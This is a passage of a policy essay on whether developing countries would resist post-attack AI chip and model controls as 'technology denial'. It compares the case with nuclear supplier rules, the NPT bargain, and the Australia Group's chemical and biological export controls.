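# Developing-country resistance to AI controls as technology denial

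## What AI controls after an attack would ask of developing countries

Technology denial is the charge that a control imposed in the name of security keeps developing countries from getting technology they need for peaceful purposes. Developing states have made this charge for decades against restrictions on nuclear, chemical and biological trade, and more recently against restrictions on artificial intelligence (AI). So far the AI restrictions have come mostly from individual governments, above all the United States, and limit what exporters may sell, but a disaster could lead to much broader controls.

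Suppose a terrorist group uses an AI model to help it make and spread a pathogen, and many thousands of people die. Investigators find that the group downloaded the model for free and ran it on rented chips in a country with no AI law. Within weeks, the leading AI states propose limits on who may obtain advanced chips, run a large data centre, or use or publish a powerful model. They want binding controls, meaning restrictions that every state is legally required to apply, because a single country that stays out could host the next attack. Most of the governments they approach make no advanced chips, have no leading AI company and did not help draft the limits. These governments could accept the controls, refuse them, or ask for something in return.

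### What the limits would cover

Compute is the processing power, mostly from specialised chips in data centres, used to train and run AI models. Training produces weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. Whoever holds the weights can run the model and alter it, for instance by removing its safeguards. A company can cut off a customer if it keeps the weights on its own servers and sells access over the internet, but not if it releases an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download.

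Chips and models are dual-use, meaning they can serve both peaceful and harmful purposes. A data centre that trains a model to spot crop disease could also train one to design a pathogen. Governments usually handle dual-use goods through export controls, which are national rules that forbid transferring listed goods, software or knowledge to foreigners, or require a licence to do so.

The proposed limits would require very different things of a developing country. A limit on chips would require almost nothing, because the seller enforces it by refusing to sell. A limit on data centres would require the host government to pass a licensing law, find out who is renting the machines and perhaps let inspectors in. Limits on open-weight models would require the most, since a copy can sit on any disk and each government would have to stop its own universities and companies from running software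 they already have. The South African Institute of International Affairs essay *Who Writes AI’s Rules When Someone Else Owns the Machines?* points out that Washington cannot switch off weights that someone has already downloaded, and gives this as the reason Malaysia built its national AI programme on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The states that make the chips could therefore probably impose chip limits despite objections, but limits on open-weight models would depend on the cooperation of the governments most likely to object.

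### Who makes the chips, and who does not

According to the research group Epoch AI, an advanced AI chip needs a processor made with the most advanced manufacturing methods, stacks of high-bandwidth memory that feed it data, and a packaging process that joins the two. Four American designers (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) took more than 90% of the world's supply of that packaging and memory by value in 2025.

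The chip designers depend on a few suppliers, which the research site MacroPolo lists by firm. Cadence and Synopsys, both American, sell the design software. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits, which cost more than $150 million each. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes about 90% of the most advanced chips. The memory comes from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. The whole chain also depends on materials and equipment from Japan, as the blogger subrishastry notes in *The Countries Behind AI's Chokepoints*.

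The chip-producing coalition is the United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, which together control the design, tools and manufacture of the most advanced AI chips. China is outside it but has a substantial chip industry of its own. Evertiq (2025), an electronics trade publication, puts China's share at 24% of chip fabrication and 30% of assembly, testing and packaging, but only 6% of chip design and 3% of design software and licensed designs. These figures cover all chips, so they overstate China's position in the most advanced ones.

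The coalition has no treaty. The nearest thing to a formal body is Pax Silica, an American initiative to secure the supply of AI models, chips and critical minerals. *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026), from the Washington think tank ITIF, lists seven countries that signed its declaration in December 2025: the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. By August 2026 there were 25 signatories, including the European Union, which joined in June, according to the European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026). Membership does not closely match chip production. Taiwan, without which there would be few advanced chips, has only guest status, according to the Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica*, while Kazakhstan has joined and contributes minerals.

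Pax Silica is also non-binding, though it pushes members towards coordinated export controls. Stanciuc (2026), in *Pax Silica*, describes a draft US State Department letter, first reported by Reuters, to 35 countries that had signed a looser American statement on AI. In the draft, the department warns them that they cannot belong to Pax Silica and China's rival framework at the same time, though Kazakhstan had joined both.

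Most developing countries are outside the coalition in a more basic sense, because they have little compute of any kind. By SAIIA's figures, the United States and China host about 86% of the world's data centre capacity and Africa about 1%. Africa's data centres mostly run models that others trained. Researchers call the two sides of this divide "Compute North" and "Compute South".

### The two groupings that speak for developing countries

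Two large groups argue the developing countries' case at the United Nations. The Non-Aligned Movement, founded in 1961 by states that wanted to stay out of both Cold War camps, often takes common positions in arms control talks. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's profile *Non-Aligned Movement (NAM)* lists 121 members. The Group of 77, formed in 1964, concentrates on economic questions. It has kept its name while growing to 134 countries, according to the group's *About the Group of 77*.

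China is not a member of the Movement but often sides with it. In 2015 Iran spoke for "the NAM and China" at the body that oversees the ban on chemical weapons. The Group of 77 counts itself as 133 member states plus China, and it issues its statements on AI in the name of "the Group of 77 and China". China is a powerful ally for developing countries, but its interests differ from theirs. It has its own chips and leading AI models. It is also the main target of American chip controls, so it gains from any general case against such controls, even if a country like Malawi never gets a data centre.

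The groupings' own members also differ in their positions. The Movement decides by consensus, which in practice means substantial agreement and can leave dissenters. Singapore is a member and also a founding signatory of Pax Silica. In November, the Deccan Chronicle's *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) reported that India, another member, had joined the United States and eight other countries in a declaration on protecting AI supply chains. The declaration provides for five working groups and imposes no immediate trade restrictions, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026). India has therefore not yet had to choose between the Movement and the declaration's other signatories, though binding controls might force it to.

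### Three routes to a country that did not write the rules

The quickest way to impose controls is through a supplier group, an informal club of exporting states that agree on common control lists and then grant or refuse licences under their own laws. The Nuclear Suppliers Group does this for nuclear goods, and the Australia Group does it for chemical and biological ones. An importing country has no vote and takes on no legal duty, but nobody will sell to it. The method works only while the group holds all the supply, and it would lose much of its effect if China were willing to sell good enough chips.

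The Security Council can make decisions that bind all 193 members of the United Nations, including the 178 that have no seat on it. In 2004 it used that power in resolution 1540 to make every state pass laws against the spread of weapons of mass destruction to terrorists. AI controls imposed this way could cover data centres and open-weight models, which a refusal to sell chips cannot. But the United States and China each hold a veto, so either could block them. The Non-Aligned Movement also dislikes the method in principle. Its *Statement by Delegation of the Republic of Uganda* (2025) warned against the Council's "continuing practice" of setting legislative requirements for member states.

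A negotiated treaty is slow because it binds only the states that join it. For the same reason, developing countries have the most to gain from one, since their signatures are worth something and they can bargain for something in return before the rule exists. On weapons proliferation, the Movement says it wants agreements that are "multilaterally negotiated, universal, comprehensive and non-discriminatory", and hardly anything but a treaty fits that description. The United States has been hostile to the idea. In February 2026 the White House technology adviser Michael Kratsios said that it "totally rejects global governance of artificial intelligence", as the Indian news site ThePrint reported. An attack that killed thousands might well change that position. If it did, the most likely course is probably a mixture, in which the coalition cuts off chips at once and then offers them back to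 states that sign.

### Four complaints inside one charge

"Technology denial" covers several complaints that call for different remedies. One is unequal treatment, where some states are allowed the technology and others are not. In its *Statement on Behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2026), which Uruguay delivered in New York in May, the G77 asks for access to computing resources and models that is "equitable, affordable and non-discriminatory". The Movement went further in its 2025 statement, claiming an "inalienable right" of states to benefit from AI for peaceful purposes and saying that measures on military AI should not undermine it. The nuclear treaty uses the same phrase for peaceful nuclear energy, but no treaty grants such a right for AI. Drafters could address unequal treatment, at least on paper, by applying the same threshold to a data centre in Virginia and one in Nairobi,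 though a country that built its data centres before the rule took effect would still be ahead.

Developing countries could still object that they had no voice in making a rule, even if the rule itself were perfectly fair. In a second *Statement on Behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2026), at Geneva in July, the group argued that AI governance will fail if only the most technologically advanced countries shape it. According to SAIIA, fewer than one in ten AI governance frameworks come from the Global South. Meeting this objection requires giving developing countries a seat in the negotiation rather than money, which is a problem for governments that want controls within weeks of an attack.

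Controls could also harm development. *AI and the Global South* (Danish, 2026), a paper from the South Centre, a research body run by developing countries, warns that these countries could end up supplying data and cheap labour while the returns go elsewhere. The Group of 77 said in its May statement that measures restricting technology flows risk widening the gap and "must be carefully examined", which is milder than a refusal. The harm would depend heavily on the type of limit. A ceiling on the very largest training clusters would affect almost nobody in Africa today, but a ban on downloading powerful open-weight models would hurt quickly, because those are the models that countries unable to train their own can afford.

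The most hostile of the four complaints is that security is a cover for commercial or strategic advantage. *From Atoms for Peace to AI for Allies* (Ahmad, 2026), published in Pakistan's *Express Tribune*, makes this case. The piece is polemical, but some facts support its case. The US government's AI Action Plan sets the goal of "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". Washington has also taken 15% of Nvidia's and AMD's sales in China as the price of a licence, although taking a share of the proceeds does not make a dangerous chip any safer. These facts don't show that the security worry is false, since a government can want both safety and market share. The accusation would be harder to sustain after a real attack, especially against controls that also bound American companies at home.

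### Refused, licensed or unaffordable

A country may lack advanced chips for different reasons. The exporting government may refuse a sale to a buyer who has the money. It may instead allow the sale with licence conditions, such as reporting who uses the chips, promising not to resell them, or making a payment like the 15%. These conditions can be light, or so heavy that they amount to a refusal. In other cases, no government has blocked the sale, but the buyer cannot pay. The Group of 77 itself separates cost from restriction, listing both "high costs and restricted access to enabling technologies."

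For the poorest countries, cost is a larger obstacle than export controls, at least for now. Danish cites International Telecommunication Union figures showing that 23% of people in low-income countries use the internet, against 94% in high-income ones. In May 2026, SAIIA reports, Kenya put a $1 billion data centre project on hold, since running it would have taken about one-third of all the power the country can generate. Lifting export controls would not have supplied that power. This weakens the claim that poor countries lack AI today because of technology denial. In negotiations, an offer to relax licensing would mean a lot to India or Saudi Arabia but very little to Malawi, which would need money and electricity first.

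When chips are scarce, a high price can keep them from a country much as a refusal would. CSIS's *The United States’ Accelerating Memory Chip Crunch* explains that the memory in AI chips has become expensive, but the largest technology firms can still afford it and secure future supply. CNAS (2026), another Washington think tank, argues that every chip sold to a competitor such as China is one fewer for American companies and democratic allies, and it wants aggressive exports to those allies to continue. Under such a policy, a developing country that is neither a competitor nor an ally could wait a long time for chips without ever being formally refused.

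## Nuclear supply restrictions and the promise of peaceful use

The charge of technology denial developed in the nuclear trade. Developing countries agreed not to build nuclear weapons and to let inspectors in. In return, they were promised access to peaceful nuclear technology, which a treaty recognised as their right. Over the following decades, the exporting states attached more and more conditions to that technology. A government offered chips in return for accepting AI controls would have good reason to study this history.

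### The exchange in the Non-Proliferation Treaty

In December 1953, US President Dwight Eisenhower proposed at the United Nations that the nuclear powers share the peaceful benefits of nuclear technology. Under the programme that followed, Atoms for Peace, the United States supplied research reactors and fuel to dozens of countries and trained their scientists. The proposal also led to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which began work in 1957. The agency promotes nuclear energy and runs safeguards, the inspections and record-keeping used to check whether anyone has diverted nuclear material to weapons.

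Peaceful and military nuclear technologies overlap. An enrichment plant raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope that splits easily, to between 3% and 5% for most power reactors. The same machines can enrich uranium to the level of about 90% that bomb designers want. Reactors also produce plutonium, which a reprocessing plant can extract from the spent fuel for use in new fuel or a bomb.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970. It divides its members into two classes. A nuclear-weapon state is one that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, which means the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China. Every other member is a non-nuclear-weapon state. The text, which the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026) reproduces, sets out the main exchange in five articles:

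- Article I: The nuclear-weapon states promise not to give nuclear weapons to anyone, or to help a non-nuclear-weapon state make them.
- Article II: The non-nuclear-weapon states promise not to make or acquire nuclear weapons.
- Article III: The non-nuclear-weapon states accept IAEA safeguards on all their peaceful nuclear activities. Every member also promises not to export nuclear material, or equipment specially designed for producing it, to a non-nuclear-weapon state without safeguards. The safeguards must avoid "hampering the economic or technological development" of members.
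- Article IV: This is the peaceful-use clause. All members have an "inalienable right" to develop and use peaceful nuclear energy, as long as they do so "in conformity with Articles I and II", and no member may be discriminated against. They also undertake to facilitate "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information, with consideration for the needs of developing areas.
- Article VI: All members promise to negotiate in good faith on ending the nuclear arms race and on disarmament.

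Some of these promises are much more precise than others. A non-nuclear-weapon state that joins today must start negotiating its safeguards agreement by the day it joins and bring it into force within eighteen months. Articles IV and VI set no quantities or deadlines and provide for no inspections. No article obliges a country to sell another country a reactor, and the nuclear-weapon states can always say they are still willing to negotiate. Developing countries therefore made their concessions early, in a form that inspectors could check, while what they received depended on later goodwill. An AI agreement that traded inspections for unspecified "access" would have the same weakness.

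### How the suppliers added conditions

Article III did not define specially designed equipment, so the exporting countries had to. Fifteen of them met in Vienna between 1971 and 1974 under a Swiss professor, Claude Zangger, and drew up a "trigger list" of goods whose export triggers a demand for safeguards. The Zangger Committee describes its understandings as having no status in international law, in a history reprinted by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies. Its rules were fairly narrow. A country outside the treaty could still buy a reactor if it let inspectors monitor that reactor, regardless of its other nuclear activities.

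India had refused to join the NPT. In May 1974 it exploded a nuclear device made with plutonium from CIRUS, a research reactor that Canada had supplied in the 1950s and that ran with American heavy water. Canada and the United States had obtained promises of peaceful use but no right to inspect. World Politics Review's *NSG's India Waiver Highlights Flawed U.S. Approach* says India misused the imports. India called the test a "peaceful nuclear explosion". This explanation was more plausible then than it sounds now, because Article V of the treaty promises to share the benefits of such explosions, which engineers in both superpowers then hoped to use for digging canals and mining. Canada did not accept the explanation and ended its nuclear cooperation with India.

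The test persuaded the main exporters that a buyer's promise was not enough. Canada, France, Japan, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom, the United States and West Germany began meeting in London in 1975, and their talks became the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG). France mattered because it was a large exporter and did not join the NPT until 1992. The group published guidelines in 1978. For enrichment and reprocessing technology, the guidelines called only for restraint by exporters.

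The NSG was inactive for more than a decade afterwards. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors discovered that Iraq, an NPT member, had run a secret weapons programme. It had bought uncontrolled dual-use goods and used them to build equipment on the control lists. The NSG responded at Warsaw in 1992 with a list of dual-use goods. It also decided that a non-nuclear-weapon state must accept "full-scope" safeguards, covering all its nuclear facilities, before it could buy anything on the trigger list.

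The full-scope safeguards condition imposed no new obligation on most developing countries, since Article III of the treaty already required such safeguards. It affected India, Pakistan and Israel, which had stayed outside the treaty and kept some facilities closed to inspectors. The suppliers also have a stronger case that other countries consented to this condition than to any of their other measures. A committee at the treaty members' 1990 review conference recommended it, and their 1995 conference endorsed it.

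Later conditions went beyond what NPT members had already accepted. In 2004 the NSG agreed on "catch-all" controls, which let exporters stop unlisted goods that might end up in a weapons programme. In 2005 it made a buyer's own export controls a criterion for supply. In June 2011 it replaced its vague request for restraint in exporting enrichment and reprocessing technology with a list of criteria. *The Revised Nuclear Suppliers Group Guidelines* (Viski, 2012) reports that the list took almost a decade to negotiate.

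The Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Guidelines for Nuclear Transfers* (2023) list the current criteria for buying enrichment or reprocessing technology. The buyer must belong to the NPT, comply with it, and have no unresolved IAEA finding of a serious breach against it. It must also commit to standards of safety and physical protection, and it must follow the NSG's guidelines even if it had no part in writing them.

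Even when a buyer meets every criterion, sellers of an enrichment plant should seek a binding promise that nobody will use it to enrich uranium beyond 20%. For established technologies, they should also avoid handing over the design knowledge that would let the buyer build a second plant. The buyer can then operate the machines without being able to copy them, much as a customer can use an AI model over the internet without receiving its weights.

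Some of the NSG's own members disliked this. The Carnegie Endowment (2011), a Washington think tank, described the 2011 rules as a patchwork compromise with governments that feared discrimination by the few countries that do nearly all commercial fuel processing.

### The Non-Aligned objection and the suppliers' reply

At the 2026 review conference in New York, Indonesia spoke on peaceful uses for the treaty members in the Non-Aligned Movement. In the *Statement by The Delegation of the Republic of Indonesia* (2026), the group complained of "undue restrictions" on exports to developing countries, including through "non inclusive and targeted export control regimes". It claimed a sovereign right to a full national fuel cycle, which includes enrichment. It also warned that the arrival of small modular reactors, a newer and more compact type, must not create new benchmarks that disadvantage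 developing countries.

In a second statement that day, on safeguards, Indonesia gave the Non-Aligned Movement's view that a country with comprehensive safeguards has done what the treaty requires, and that any further restriction on supplying it breaches the treaty's "letter and spirit". The Movement does support some supply controls. It wants a complete ban on nuclear exports to countries that are outside the treaty and have uninspected facilities, which is stricter than the exporters' own practice. It also wants the nuclear-weapon states to put all their facilities under safeguards. By the same reasoning, a developing country could accept inspections of its data centres and still object strongly if the chip exporters later added conditions.

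The suppliers reply that Article IV protects peaceful nuclear energy only "in conformity with Articles I and II". A country seeking a bomb therefore cannot invoke it, and an exporter may refuse to sell if it has good reason to suspect that a buyer is seeking one. Inspections can settle the doubt for most goods, but enrichment is harder because a country with a plant could expel the inspectors and produce bomb material fairly quickly. Exporters therefore want assurance about a buyer's future intentions as well as its present conduct. The White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary on New Rules on Sensitive Nuclear Trade* (2011) described the American position as ensuring access to peaceful nuclear energy for "nations in good standing".

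The treaty's text partly supports each side. It does not forbid a non-nuclear-weapon state from enriching uranium under safeguards, and Brazil, Germany, Japan and the Netherlands have all done so. But "the fullest possible exchange" is a loose phrase, and reading it as obliging a government to sell a particular plant to a particular buyer would be a stretch. The text also does not settle who decides whether a buyer is conforming. The Movement calls the IAEA the "sole competent authority" for verifying safeguards obligations, while the NSG's guidelines let each exporter add conditions "as a matter of national policy".

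The suppliers also say the complaint is exaggerated. In its own history, the NSG maintains that its members have refused listed goods to few parties to the NPT, and that almost all refusals concerned states with uninspected nuclear programmes. This is probably true of formal refusals, but it leaves out governments that never applied because they expected a refusal, and those that found the conditions too burdensome. The NSG adds, fairly, that most of its members are themselves big importers and must give the same assurances as outsiders.

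The NSG's answer on participation is weaker. The group in effect acknowledges that outsiders resent rules "made without their participation", and says it understands why. Delegates at the 1995 conference agreed on a text calling for wider participation in consultations on writing and reviewing such guidelines. The NSG has since held seminars, briefed outsiders and put an explanatory video on its website. It has also grown to 48 governments, including Brazil, China and South Africa, but countries that are not suppliers still have no vote.

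Past review conferences handled the dispute by adopting language that each side wanted. In 2000 members asked suppliers to ensure that their guidelines "do not hamper the development of nuclear energy for peaceful uses". In 2010 they encouraged states to draw on "multilaterally negotiated and agreed guidelines" for their export controls. The 2026 conference, which ended on 22 May, was the third in a row to end without an agreed document, after those in 2015 and 2022.

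That failure followed a dispute over Iran, and export controls did not cause it. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that the United States insisted on criticizing Iran in the draft, which said that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". Iran refused to accept this and objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its safeguarded nuclear facilities. The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, decided not to put the draft forward. Russia, China and Iran then blocked even an agreement on improving the review process, according to Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026).

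The conference still affects how developing countries see the bargain. Western governments could point to the IAEA board's finding that Iran had broken its safeguards obligations. Iran could reply that accepting inspectors had not protected its facilities from bombing, and the Movement asked for a binding treaty against such attacks. Flatoff and Kimball describe how the five nuclear-weapon states worked together to remove specific disarmament commitments from the draft. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) reports that its disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, warned that those states are wrong to assume others will keep their obligations regardless. The next review conference is in 2031.

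### "Nuclear apartheid" and the exemption for India

India belongs to the Non-Aligned Movement but not to the NPT, so it takes no part in the Movement's statements at review conferences. The treaty's Non-Aligned members want exporters to honour the bargain, but India took the more radical position of rejecting it because it permanently divides states into two classes. India tested its first device seven years after the treaty's cut-off date for recognising nuclear-weapon states, so it could join only by giving up its weapons.

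Indian officials called this "apartheid". In 1967 the diplomat V. C. Trivedi told the disarmament talks in Geneva that countries might tolerate apartheid in nuclear weapons but not in peaceful atomic development. By 1998, when India carried out further nuclear tests, the complaint was about the weapons themselves. Jaswant Singh, who became foreign minister that year, argued in the essay *Against Nuclear Apartheid* that the great powers relied on nuclear deterrence for their own safety while telling India, which borders nuclear-armed China, to do without it. By then the restrictions on India had spread beyond nuclear goods to include powerful computers.

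The word fits the treaty's cut-off date, because no later conduct can change a state's status under it. It fits less well with the treaty's membership, since more than 180 non-nuclear-weapon states chose to join. Many of them were developing countries that wanted their neighbours to forgo nuclear weapons too.

In 2005 the United States decided to resume civil nuclear trade with India, which required the NSG to waive its 1992 condition. The group did so in September 2008. According to the NSG's history, India had agreed in return to separate its civil nuclear facilities from its military ones, place the civil ones under safeguards and accept wider inspection rights there. It also promised to continue its moratorium on testing and follow the NSG's guidelines. Exporters could then supply the inspected civil facilities, while India kept its weapons and its military plants stayed closed to inspectors.

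The suppliers had an argument for the exemption, since it put more Indian reactors under inspection and tied a capable exporter to their rules. But if the 1992 condition had been applied neutrally, no country with uninspected weapons plants could have qualified. The group exempted India by name instead of setting criteria that Pakistan or Israel could also have tried to meet. India was a large potential market for reactors and, for Washington, a counterweight to China. A small country with the same nuclear record probably would not have received the same treatment.

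The exemption was especially awkward for countries that had given up nuclear weapons in return for access, because India had kept its weapons and now had much of the same access. The Non-Aligned demand for a ban on supply to non-members "without exception" covers India, although the statement does not name it. However, The Hindu (2011) reported that the Noordwijk criteria would effectively nullify the exemption for enrichment and reprocessing technology, because they required NPT membership. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn noted that the new rules did not affect reactors or fuel.

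India's example could lead a government to conclude that refusing to join AI controls and building its own technology eventually brings better terms. But India waited 34 years for those terms, and it had a large scientific establishment and a huge domestic market to bargain with.

### Brazil and the Additional Protocol

Iraq's secret programme also exposed a gap in the inspections. Under an ordinary safeguards agreement, inspectors mostly check material that the government has declared. In 1997 the IAEA produced a model Additional Protocol, which requires states that adopt it to provide more information and let inspectors visit places where they have declared no nuclear material. Without such a protocol, the IAEA can conclude that declared material is in peaceful use, but it can't give credible assurance that nothing is hidden. About 140 states have brought one into force. The 2010 review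 conference called signing one a sovereign decision, so a state can refuse without breaking any rule.

Brazil refused to sign the IAEA's Additional Protocol. Jonas, Carlson and Goorevich set out its reasons in *The NSG Decision on Sensitive Nuclear Transfers*. Brazil says that the protocol puts heavier demands on states without nuclear weapons while the nuclear-weapon states fail to honour their promise to disarm, and that the extra rules would cost money and hold back its nuclear industry. It also argues that it already offers unusual assurance, because since 1991 it and Argentina have inspected each other's facilities through a joint agency, alongside the IAEA. Argentina had not signed a protocol either when the article appeared, before the 2015 review conference.

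Jonas and colleagues point out a weakness in Brazil's technical case. The joint agency checks declared material, so it does little about the possibility of a secret site. Brazil's political argument does not depend on the technical one. Brazil had accepted one set of obligations in exchange for promises that it considers unfulfilled, and its remaining leverage was to refuse further obligations.

Brazil lost little by refusing the Additional Protocol, at least under the NSG's rules. The 2011 criteria for enrichment and reprocessing technology require the protocol or, "pending this", a regional arrangement approved by the IAEA's board, wording that accommodated Brazil and Argentina. Both countries belong to the NSG, which needs unanimous consent to change its guidelines, so either could have blocked a version that excluded them. Egypt has also refused the protocol, because Israel remains outside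 the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but Egypt is not in the NSG and the criteria make no similar exception for it. A seat in AI negotiations would therefore have practical value for developing countries.

### Did denial slow nuclear programmes?

India's electricity supply suffered more from the restrictions than its weapons programme did. Canada withdrew before finishing a second power reactor in Rajasthan, which India did not get running until 1981. India had planned for 10,000 megawatts of nuclear power by 2000 but reached less than 3,000. By 2008 a uranium shortage had cut its reactors to roughly half capacity. Poor planning at home was partly to blame, but foreign fuel would have helped. Bombs need far less uranium than power stations do, and India was able to test again in 1998. Indian industry had meanwhile learned to build its own reactors.

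Refusal led some other governments to develop enrichment themselves. France backed out of supplying Pakistan with a reprocessing plant in 1978, but Pakistan was already working on enrichment with centrifuge designs that the engineer A. Q. Khan had taken from the Netherlands. Argentina and Brazil both developed enrichment in secret while the United States was restricting nuclear supplies, and announced it in the 1980s. South Korea is stronger evidence for denial, because it gave up a French reprocessing plant in 1976 and never built a bomb. But it depended on American troops for its defence, so Washington could threaten it with much more than the loss of a sale.

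Researchers disagree about how well supply restrictions prevent nuclear weapons programmes. Matthew Fuhrmann, in *Spreading Temptation* (2009), found that countries receiving peaceful nuclear assistance were more likely to start weapons programmes, which supports caution by suppliers. R. Scott Kemp, in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014), argued that small teams with modest resources could develop centrifuges without much foreign help, so governments should not expect export controls to stop them. Jacques Hymans, in *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions* (2012), blamed the slow progress of many newer programmes mainly on bad management by their governments. If he is right, exporters have taken credit for some delays they did not cause.

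On this evidence, denial probably delayed countries with weak industries much more than large ones that were willing to fund a domestic programme. The most advanced chips are far harder to make domestically than an early centrifuge, so chip controls might delay a determined country for longer, but that advantage does not extend to open-weight models.

### What Non-Aligned governments say and what they do

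The Movement's joint statements are a poor guide to how individual members will act. *Nuclear Politics and the Non-Aligned Movement* (2012), by William Potter and Gaukhar Mukhatzhanova, describes a group with long-standing shared principles on disarmament and equal rights, whose members often act pragmatically on their own interests. In February 2006 the IAEA's board voted by 27 to 3, with five abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council. Cuba, Syria and Venezuela voted against. Indonesia and South Africa abstained. Egypt, India, Singapore and Sri Lanka voted in favour, although all four belonged to the Movement, which defended Iran's right to a full fuel cycle.

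Members of the Non-Aligned Movement have also made very different choices about further controls. Indonesia, which delivered the complaints in 2026, has had an Additional Protocol in force since 1999. South Africa joined the NSG. The United Arab Emirates went furthest, giving up enrichment and reprocessing on its own territory in a 2009 agreement with the United States in return for nuclear cooperation. The Movement calls the right it gave up inalienable. The Emirates then bought four power reactors from South Korea. It could see what it was getting and had the money to pay for it. A coalition seeking signatures on AI controls should expect most Non-Aligned governments to endorse a joint protest, and some of them to sign anyway if the offer is specific enough.

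## The Australia Group and the dispute over chemical and biological export controls

The dispute over chemical and biological trade involves goods far more ordinary than those in the nuclear dispute. Few developing countries will order an enrichment plant, but nearly all buy industrial chemicals, laboratory equipment and vaccines. The Australia Group is the supplier group for this trade. Its members agree on which goods need an export license and tell each other which buyers they have refused.

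### From Iraq's mustard gas to an exporters' club

In early 1984, United Nations investigators found that Iraq had used chemical weapons against Iran. Iraq had bought at least some of the ingredients through legitimate trade, according to the Australia Group's *History*. One was thiodiglycol, which is used to make mustard gas. *Four Decades of the Australia Group*, published by the Indian defence research institute MP-IDSA, notes that textile makers also used large amounts of it at the time.

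Several governments responded by requiring export licences for such chemicals, but their rules differed and buyers soon looked for ways around them. Australia proposed that the licensing countries coordinate, and fifteen of them met with the European Commission in Brussels in June 1985. In the early 1990s, after evidence that Iraq and others had diverted ordinary equipment to biological weapons, the members added biological goods to their controls.

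The Group now has 42 member countries and the European Union. Australia is its permanent chair, and members decide by consensus. It is not based on a treaty, so a member that ignores its guidelines breaks no international law. China, Russia, Brazil and Iran are not members (Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, *Fact Sheet*, 2023).

### How the controls work

According to *The Australia Group at 40* (Brockmann, 2025), the Group has five common control lists. They cover ingredients for chemical weapons, equipment for chemical plants, equipment for biological work, human and animal pathogens and toxins, and plant pathogens. Members apply them through their own licensing laws.

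Suppose a vaccine maker in a non-member country orders a large fermenter, a tank for growing microbes, from a German company. Large fermenters are on the equipment list, so the company needs a licence from the German government. Officials consider the factors in the Australia Group's *Guidelines for Transfers of Sensitive Chemical or Biological Items* (2015), including the fermenter's stated use, whether the buyer has misused earlier purchases, what biological work the buyer's country does, and how effective that country's export controls are. They should refuse if they conclude that the buyer wants the fermenter for a weapons programme or that someone is likely to divert it. Before approving the sale, they must also satisfy themselves about resale, for instance by getting the buyer's promise to ask permission first.

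If Germany refuses, it is supposed to notify the other members. The vaccine maker may then try a Japanese company. Under the "no undercut" policy, which dates from 1993, Japan can license a similar machine for the same buyer only after consulting Germany. Japan may still approve the sale, but few governments would want to explain ignoring a warning if the machine were later found in a weapons plant.

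Like the nuclear suppliers, members also have catch-all controls on unlisted goods, but the no-undercut policy does not apply to exports refused under these controls.

The guidelines do not require members to explain a refusal to the buyer or hear an appeal, and members keep their exchanges about refusals confidential. The factor on the buyer's national export controls also puts poor countries at a disadvantage, because they have less money for licensing offices and customs inspectors.

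### What the two treaties promise

Two treaties ban biological and chemical weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), in force since 1975, has no inspectors. The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), in force since 1997, has an inspectorate in The Hague, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). Members of both treaties must keep dangerous goods from weapons makers, and have also promised not to obstruct peaceful trade.

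Article III of the BWC forbids members to transfer biological weapons or agents for making them "to any recipient whatsoever", or to help anyone acquire them. Article X gives members a right to "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information for peaceful purposes. It also requires them to implement the treaty in a way that avoids "hampering the economic or technological development" of other members. The Soviet Union proposed this wording in 1971, adapting it from Article IV of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and it caused little argument then, according to *Options for International Cooperation under Article X of the Biological Weapons Convention* (Revill and Garzón Maceda, eds., 2022).

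Article XI of the CWC repeats the promise not to hamper development. It also bars members from maintaining restrictions on peaceful chemical trade with each other that are "incompatible with the obligations undertaken under this Convention", even if the restrictions come from another international agreement. Members must also review their trade rules to make them consistent with the treaty.

Non-Aligned governments argue that these clauses give members a right to buy the goods once they have given up the weapons, and that Article XI forbids groups of exporters from restricting such purchases. The exporters respond that Article X protects exchange only "for peaceful purposes", so somebody has to check the purpose, and that a licensing requirement that stops a weapons programme can't be incompatible with a treaty against weapons. Neither treaty forbids licensing or specifies who should settle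 a dispute over a refused licence.

The exporters once encouraged the Non-Aligned reading of Article XI. In August 1992, as the CWC negotiations were ending, Australia's ambassador Paul O'Sullivan said in Geneva, on the Group's behalf, that its members would review their controls with the aim of removing them for treaty members in full compliance. More than thirty years later, the Group's lists still apply to sales to treaty members.

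The Group's guidelines also give buyers less assurance than the treaties, which protect trade for peaceful purposes. The guidelines are not intended to impede trade that "could not contribute" to chemical or biological weapons. A fermenter for making vaccines has a peaceful purpose but could contribute to a weapon. The same is true of almost everything on the lists, so the guidelines protect very little of the trade in listed goods.

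### The Non-Aligned case, premise by premise

The Non-Aligned Movement (2022) and China made much of their case in a joint statement that Azerbaijan delivered at the CWC's annual conference. The demand for a way to settle disputes comes from the Movement's proposals under the BWC. Put together, the argument runs as follows:

1. Members gave up the weapons, and access to peaceful technology is part of what they received. The Movement calls Article XI "one of the core objectives" of the CWC.
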